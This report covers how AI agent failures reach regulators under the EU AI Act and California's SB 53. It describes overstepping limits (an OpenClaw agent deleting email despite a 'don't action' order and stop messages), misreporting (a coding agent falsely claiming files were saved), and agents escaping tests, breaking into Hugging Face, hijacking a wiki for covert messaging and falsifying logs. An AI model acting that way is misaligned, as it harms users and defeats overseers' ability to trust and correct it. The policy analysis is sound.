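# Incident reporting and monitoring as early warning of AI agent failures

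## What an agent failure is and how word of it reaches a regulator

Incident reporting means recording accidents and close calls in a common form and passing them to someone who can compare them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how aviation and other safety-critical fields use such reports to find the root cause of a single accident and to spot patterns across many accidents and near misses. Drug safety also uses weaker evidence, such as patients' reports of their own reactions to medicines through Britain's Yellow Card scheme. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI failures that users post online, notes that such reports are valuable in aggregate even though nobody can vouch for each one.

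Regulators have begun to want the same kind of information about AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line, email or a payment account. They can learn of an agent's failure from outside in three ways. Some laws require companies to report certain failures to an authority. Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect cases largely from the press (the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries). Analysts can also gather evidence that users and agents leave online through open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly available data.

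### Terms

Definitions of an agent differ in wording more than in substance. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which a large language model plans its next step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and plans again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Their definition excludes systems without this loop, such as a chatbot that only answers one question at a time.

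The developer is the company that builds the model; EU law calls it the provider. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the AI system, such as a bank or one person with a computer at home. A third party often supplies the harness.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's general terms for failures. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. A serious AI incident involves a death or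 serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm to rights, property, communities or the environment. Many small incidents can add up to a serious one, which matters for agents because most known agent failures are small. European and American laws set their own thresholds.

This scheme classifies events by the harm they cause. If an agent disobeys its user but causes no harm, the event is at most a hazard, not an incident. That is awkward for early warning, because a regulator would most like to hear about disobedience before it does damage.

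### Why agents are harder to watch than chatbots

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if the person who sees it believes it or acts on it. An agent acts without waiting for a person to judge its output, and it takes many steps in a row, so errors accumulate. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over a workflow of 20. If the errors were independent, it would get all 20 steps right about 36 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of current models, but at any error rate above zero, the chance of an error-free run would fall with each added step. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the related point that people have fewer opportunities to intervene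 when an agent goes wrong.

Many of an agent's steps take place in systems that belong to somebody else. Bret Greenstein, an AI executive at a consulting firm, described to Goldman an agent that emailed his dry cleaner, settled the pickup time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told him the job was done. If the errand had gone wrong, the cleaner, the email service and the camera company would have held the evidence, and the cleaner might not have known that software was writing the emails.

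OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, shows how many parties one agent can involve. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) explains in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that the software typically relies on an outside company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and may send that company the user's messages, files and emails as context. Anyone may have written its add-ons, which come from public marketplaces. The activity log stays with the user, by default in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. No single party therefore has a full record of what happened. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts, told parliament in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (2026) that users of autonomous assistants find it hard to see where their data goes, and that responsibility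 for what an assistant does becomes unclear.

Some damage goes unreported because nobody checks an agent's false claim that a job is done. In one of the deployed cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 told its user that it had saved files to disk when it had not, and confirmed this when the user asked it to check. The data was lost. In another, an agent running a model from the Chinese company Moonshot passed itself off as Claude Opus for seven hours. Both cases rest on what users posted, and both became public because the user eventually found out.

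### From a failure to a warning

Between an agent's failure and a regulator's warning lie seven steps:

1. The failure happens. An agent deletes, sends, buys or publishes something it should not have.
2. Someone notices that something is wrong, either the deployer or a third party whose system the agent touched.
3. Someone recognises it as an AI failure. A missing file can look like a colleague's slip, an ordinary software bug or a break-in.
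4. Someone records it, in a log, a screenshot, a complaint or a formal report.
5. The record reaches an authority, directly or through the press, a database or an analyst's search.
6. The authority interprets it: what failed, how badly, and whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.
7. The authority acts, for instance by questioning the developer or warning other users.

A case has to survive every step, so losses multiply. If half of all failures got through each of the four steps from noticing to arrival, one in sixteen would reach an authority. (The halves are invented; estimating the real shares is a problem of its own.)

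Each case has four important dates. Occurrence is when the failure happened, detection when someone became aware of it, notification when someone told an authority, and publication when the public could read about it. Damage can spread between occurrence and detection because nobody knows to stop it, while legal deadlines mostly limit the time between detection and notification. Analysts who confuse the dates can also produce false trends. If a database's editors work through a backlog in June, a chart by date of entry will have a spike in June even if agents failed no more often that month.

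### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent cleared out the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She had asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The failure happened in deployment, on her real inbox, after Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble.

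Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which has to hold every email the agent reads as well as the conversation with the user. When the window fills up, the software compacts the older contents and loses detail. Yue concluded that compaction had removed the condition she had set but kept the task.

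Yue noticed at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her post with a description of her screenshot, which shows her asking the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that puts everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it is on a keep list. Yue could not halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the processes. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters later told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her four messages was just that word. If the commenters were right, part of the failure was a stop control that a user in a hurry could easily miss.

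The event was easy to recognise as an AI failure because the commands were scrolling past in the chat. Yue recorded it by posting the screenshots on X, and the case spread quickly. Goldman's article in *Fortune* appeared on 23 February, and the OECD's monitor has an entry with the same date. On 25 February, *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, mentioned the case, citing a security firm's blog. None of the published accounts mentions a report by Yue, Meta or OpenClaw's makers to any authority.

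The accounts disagree about the extent of the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the "entire inbox". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, refers to hundreds of emails and classes the event as an incident with harm to property. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The difference determines which of the OECD's terms applies, because an attempt that did Yue no harm would be a near miss. The figure of "hundreds" also appears in the agent's apology, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces. In it, the agent refers to emails it had trashed and archived, and mail services commonly let users restore both.

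The cause is also unknown. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", which seems to contradict her theory that compaction had erased the rule. But the reply is weak evidence, because her question had just restated the rule and a language model can produce an apology that fits whatever text it is given. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. Finding the cause would require the agent's logs and the text the model received at each step, neither of which a screenshot contains.

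The authorities that picked up the story did not always report it correctly either. ThaiCERT presented a warning about OpenClaw from the Dutch data protection authority as a result of the inbox case, but Aerdts's answer to parliament dates that warning to 12 February, before Yue's post.

ThaiCERT passed on advice to run such agents in restricted environments with as few permissions as possible. In March, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued an alert that listed the deletion of emails through misread commands among OpenClaw's risks, according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026); The Hacker News (2026) reported the same concern. In May, IMDA advised users to enforce human approval through system controls, because instructions in a prompt can be bypassed or "forgotten". That advice closely fits Yue's account, but neither the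 Chinese coverage nor the Singaporean guidance mentions her. Authorities also had many other reasons to worry about OpenClaw. By late April, the vulnerability tracker OpenCVE, which IMDA cites, listed more than 400 published vulnerabilities related to it.

The four dates are less certain than they appear in the databases. *Fortune* published at 2:33 PM Eastern time on 23 February, and the screenshot begins at 6:00 PM, so unless Yue was in a time zone well to the east, the deletion happened on 22 February or earlier. Both databases use 23 February. Judging by the messages, the deletions were detected within minutes. There is no date for notification. Publication took place on several dates, including 18 June, when the AI Incident Database created its entry, 115 days after the date it gives for the event.

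### Had the user stayed silent

Without Yue's post, the chain would have stopped at the fourth step, and only she would have noticed and understood the failure. Other traces existed, but nobody had a reason to look at them. Unless she had changed the default, the agent's log sat in a folder that the next restart would empty. If the agent relied on an outside company's model, as OpenClaw usually does, that company received her messages and parts of her mail, but her angry capitals were unlikely to stand out among other users' traffic. Her mail service would have recorded an authorised account moving messages to the trash, which is routine. OpenClaw's makers supply code that runs on other people's machines, so they would probably not have seen the failure.

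All the later records depend on that one post. The AI Incident Database lists a single press report, a Business Insider article about what Yue had shared. The OECD's monitor works from news coverage, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the case by searching X. Although the three collections used different methods, they share one source, so their agreement adds little to Yue's word that the event happened, and anyone who adds their counts together will count it three times.

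Yue was also an unusual witness. She understood what she was seeing, she had an audience, and the irony of her job title made the story attractive to reporters. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news favour novel and emotive events with a human story, or with grave and measurable harm such as a death, and miss technical failures that lack these features. An accountant who lost emails in the same way might have blamed the mail program or only complained to a colleague. A company whose agent deletes customer records has a commercial reason not to publicise the failure, so a regulator depends on a legal duty to report or on somebody outside the company noticing.

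## Collecting mandatory reports under European Union law

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires two groups of companies to report what it calls serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or migration control, report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on, report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A recruitment agent running on a large commercial model could fall under both articles, with the agent's maker reporting under Article 73 and the model's maker under Article 55.

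### The definition of a serious incident

Both articles depend on the definition in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an event or malfunction involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both "serious and irreversible";
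- a breach of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The Act leaves many of these words vague. For example, it does not state how much money a company must lose before the harm to its property is serious. An early academic article, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, raises the question of how anyone could apply the threshold uniformly, given that crossing it starts the reporting process.

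The list omits near misses, as does the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Yet the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 includes early warning for authorities among the purposes of the reporting duty, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

### Article 73: high-risk systems

When a high-risk system on the EU market is involved in a serious incident, its provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where it occurred. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* quotes the general deadline, which requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

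The limit is shorter, at 10 days, if someone dies, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It has only two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or if there is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the text that activeMind.legal reproduces.

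Deployers' reports also matter because deployers are often the first to notice a failure. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Some providers of high-risk systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. For their stand-alone systems, Article 73 requires them to report only incidents that infringe fundamental rights.

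The fine for a missed report depends on the law of each member state. Infobae gives €15 million as the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, but Article 99 applies that ceiling to a list of provisions that does not include the reporting duty in Article 73. The fine for misleading a national authority does have an EU-wide ceiling, which a commentary on Mondaq puts at €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover.

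Article 73 would not have covered the OpenClaw inbox case even if Summer Yue had been working in the EU. A personal email assistant is not among the high-risk uses, and losing some recoverable emails is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. Most of the general-purpose agents that people run on their own computers also fall outside Article 73 because they are not high-risk uses.

### The start date of Article 73

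The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for its high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them because the technical standards companies needed and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

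The reporting duty in Article 73 probably already applies on paper, although it is not obvious whether the delay to other parts of the Act also covers it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. The European Commission's online edition of the Act places Article 73 in Chapter IX, which deals with monitoring products after sale. An unofficial copy of the text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date.

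In practice, Article 73 binds almost nobody. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Chapter III. Cuatrecasas describes the postponed dates as the application dates for systems classified under those rules. The most natural reading is that a regulator cannot count on any Article 73 reports before 2 December 2027. Even then, reports may be slow to arrive because the Act gives a grace period to systems already on the market.

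The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice dated 26 September 2025, presented only a draft and a draft reporting template. Companies could comment until 7 November. Critics were still writing about a draft in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since issued a final version.

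### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

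The phrase "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code repeats Article 73's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days for the corresponding harms. It also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Act's definition doesn't include, within five days.

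In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving these models. According to act legal, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The draft guidance on Article 73 is separate. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes it as further detail on the reports that providers of high-risk systems must submit to national authorities.

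The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 with the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
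| To whom | National market surveillance authority | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; the Code adds the same limits by type of harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| In practice from | 2 December 2027 at the earliest, on the likeliest reading | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
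| Maximum fine | National law decides | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Intrusions that cause no serious harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack, since it led to none of the listed outcomes, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

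The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, which Fischer and Presta cite, take a wider view and count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Code's five-day limit also supports the wider view, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. A signatory that did not report a break-in would therefore break its commitment and find it harder to show that it complies with Article 55. Whether the Commission could fine it for not reporting would depend on a court accepting the wider definition.

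An intrusion could still meet the Act's own test, for example if the agent exposed personal data. The provider might then have infringed EU data protection law, which exists to protect a fundamental right. Fischer and Presta note that most of the rogue attacks reported so far exposed no personal data. Whether an intrusion meets the test may therefore depend on what was on the server, even though the agent's failure is the same.

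Some agent behaviour fits no reporting category. In spring 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the rules set no obvious deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had classed the case as misalignment, meaning a model acting in ways its makers did not intend, and had not handled it as a security incident. This classification placed the event outside the Code's five-day category.

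### Models still in testing

The Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic intrusions that became public the same month all began in tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out. The Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, so the term poorly describes an agent that got out by accident.

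The Commission argues that the duties apply to these cases anyway. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the obligations for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large training run. An official who spoke anonymously to Euronews was more cautious, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On this view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

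Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that treating an escaped agent as having been put into service was "a bit of a stretch". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is hard to apply to an unreleased model that has already interacted with real systems, because it is product legislation and depends on events such as placing a product on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing.

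The lifecycle argument is strong when a company tests a model that is already on sale, because the provider already has duties for that model and the test is part of its lifecycle. The argument is weak for a model that has never been released, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. The official's version is also less useful for early warning, because if the Act starts to apply only when an escape affects the market, a company has no duty to report an escape that it contains before then.

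### What the companies reported in 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office could use its new powers, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the break-ins before making them public. Anthropic had announced the day before that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, quotes an official who expected more information from both companies and left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

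It is not known whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission before or after the case became public. The agents were active on the wiki from 11 May to 2 July, according to Infobae, and outside researchers made the case public. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said that it had received an incident report from the company, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to give the filing date, which is needed to judge whether there was "undue delay". The date on which OpenAI detected the incident is not public either, but Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks before the company spoke about it. Regnier added that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

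In a third OpenAI case, in May, models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Soares, citing the news outlet Euractiv, writes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required. If Soares describes the Commission's position correctly, the Commission already treats some escapes from testing as reportable, regardless of what the lawyers think. The duty to report applied in May, but the power to fine did not yet exist.

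### Requests for information, and whether there is an investigation

Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and it did so within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first letters to 24 August and says they were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq gives 29 August. The letters probably went out on the earlier date, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side.

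Mondaq describes two sets of letters. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name any recipient. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had not sent requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

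The press named the companies. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the story, the AI Office sent the two companies requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* later reported that Virkkunen had confirmed at a summit in Dublin that an investigation had been opened. Fischer and Presta also wrote that the AI Office had opened one.

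Virkkunen's speech does not support that. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes the passage and notes that Virkkunen did not name the companies. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August letters covered the same subjects, so Virkkunen may have been referring to them and not to a new step aimed at two companies.

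The AI Office was making inquiries, including requests for information that, according to Euronews, went to OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public record of formal proceedings against either company, or of a finding that either broke the law. Requests for information come before formal proceedings, according to Mondaq. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or answering misleadingly "is finable on its own".

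These requests help with early warning because the AI Office can ask about a failure that a company judged too minor to report. But the office has to know what to ask about. Nobody's routine monitoring caught the wiki episode, as The Next Web points out, and the office would not have known to ask about it before the researchers published. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Euronews reported the experts' concern that many incidents may go unreported.

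### Failures with more than one cause

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one AI system, one event and one cause. Their main example is algorithmic collusion in the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to one another and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them.

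A reporting duty can miss harm that arises from the interaction of two AI systems. In a simplified example, two filling stations on the same road use pricing software from different companies. One program tries a slightly higher price, the other matches it instead of undercutting it, and both learn that the higher price is more profitable, so drivers lose money. When the two software companies check their products, each finds that its program set prices as designed. Neither can establish that its own system caused the harm, and Article 73 requires a report only after a provider has found a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Detecting the problem would require comparing the two stations' price histories, and neither company has both.

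Better guidance would not catch this example, so it is a weaker criticism of the guidance than it first appears. Fuel pricing is not a high-risk use under the Act, and higher petrol prices probably do not count as serious harm to property. Both limits are in the Act, and guidance cannot widen it. For high-risk systems, the Commission has some room, because the definition covers a malfunction that leads to harm "indirectly". It could state in the guidance that a system that contributes to a harm must be reported even if other systems also contributed. Fernández Ashman and colleagues ask for something close to this, an explicit recognition that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems.

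They also object to the assumption that an incident is a single event, citing a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group had split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually and had given them to Claude without the context. No single task would have been a reportable incident. This case bears more on Article 55, since Claude is a general-purpose model and Anthropic its provider, but the difficulty is the same under either article. When an incident consists of hundreds of small steps, there is no obvious moment at which a company becomes aware of it and the reporting period begins.

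The paper, written in January, also criticized the draft for giving users, academics and civil society no way to report failures themselves. The AI Office has since opened several channels.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three channels that the AI Office offers alongside its enforcement powers, each for a different group.

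Any person or organisation can use the complaints tool if they suspect that a provider or deployer has broken the AI Act's rules on AI systems within the AI Office's remit. Complainants must identify themselves, describe what happened and name the country where it happened. The AI Office handles the complaint confidentially and may pass it to a national authority. The tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents.

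The whistleblower tool lets people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors or compliance staff, report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. It covers providers of general-purpose models as well as AI systems within the AI Office's remit, so an employee who knew of an unreported escape could use it.

**The downstream channel** is for companies that build an AI system on another company's general-purpose model and suspect the model's provider of breaching Articles 53 to 55. The complaining company must give reasons and sign the form. For example, a company could complain if its customer-service agent began to misbehave after a model update.

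The AI Office mostly oversees AI systems built by the same company or group as their underlying model, as Mondaq explains, along with AI that is part of the very largest online platforms and search engines. A user whose ChatGPT agent caused harm could therefore complain to the AI Office. If an OpenClaw agent using the same OpenAI model did the same damage, its user would normally have to go to a national authority, because OpenAI did not make OpenClaw.

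Outsiders who discover a model provider's failure have the worst options for reporting it. The researchers who traced the OpenAI agents on the German wiki were not OpenAI insiders, and studying the agents' traces did not make them downstream providers. The complaints tool would not have accepted a complaint from them that OpenAI had failed to report. They could still have written to the AI Office, as anyone can, but they would have had no form, reference number or promise of an answer.

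The Scientific Panel offers an indirect route. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask for measures. An alert must name the provider and give the facts and reasons behind it, so researchers who found traces like those on the wiki would first have to convince the panel that the traces were real and that a particular provider's agents had left them.

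## Collecting reports in the United States and other countries

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test, so the existing reporting duties come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government has relied on demands, voluntary commitments and guidance. The guidance is not binding, but it covers far more agent failures than any of the state laws.

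### Who must report under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts the reporting duty on developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Fine-tuning and other later changes to the model count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

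Every frontier developer must report, but the state can fine only the large ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. Deployers and companies that build agents on somebody else's model have no reporting duty. If an OpenClaw agent running on one of OpenAI's frontier models escaped its user's control and injured someone, any duty to report would fall on OpenAI, which might never learn of the incident.

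### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report any of these four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
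- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

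These thresholds are much higher than the EU's. If an agent destroyed a company's customer records at a cost of $10 million, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident would fit none of the four descriptions, but it might well count as serious harm to property under the EU's definition.

Only the deception category of the definition applies before anyone suffers harm, so only it could give the state an early warning. It is also the hardest category to apply, because someone has to judge how much the behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, since it has the evidence and decides whether to file a report.

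### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

Developers must report an incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. They may amend a report if they learn more later. Both periods start at discovery, so a company does not miss either deadline by noticing a failure late.

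Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same channel. The researchers who traced OpenAI's agents on the German wiki had no suitable form in Brussels but would have had one in California. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from these summaries about dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory that has not yet led to a reportable incident, although a company's assessment may omit the individual events behind it. Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the attorney general or a federal authority. The law protects them from retaliation if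 they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken it or poses a specific and substantial danger.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' disclosures from California's public records law, so the public will see very little of them. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and aggregates information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models large enough to be covered by the law, so the office may have to leave out many details to keep the companies anonymous.

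### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August 2026 that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local (2026) that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

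The officials were clearly right about most of the definition. The breach began in a test and did not kill or injure anyone, so the categories for weights and loss of control do not apply. No published account describes harm close to 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The deception category is less clear. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and no other category has this exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a broader explanation, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. A test of hacking skill is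 not obviously designed to produce falsified logs, so the exclusion may not apply.

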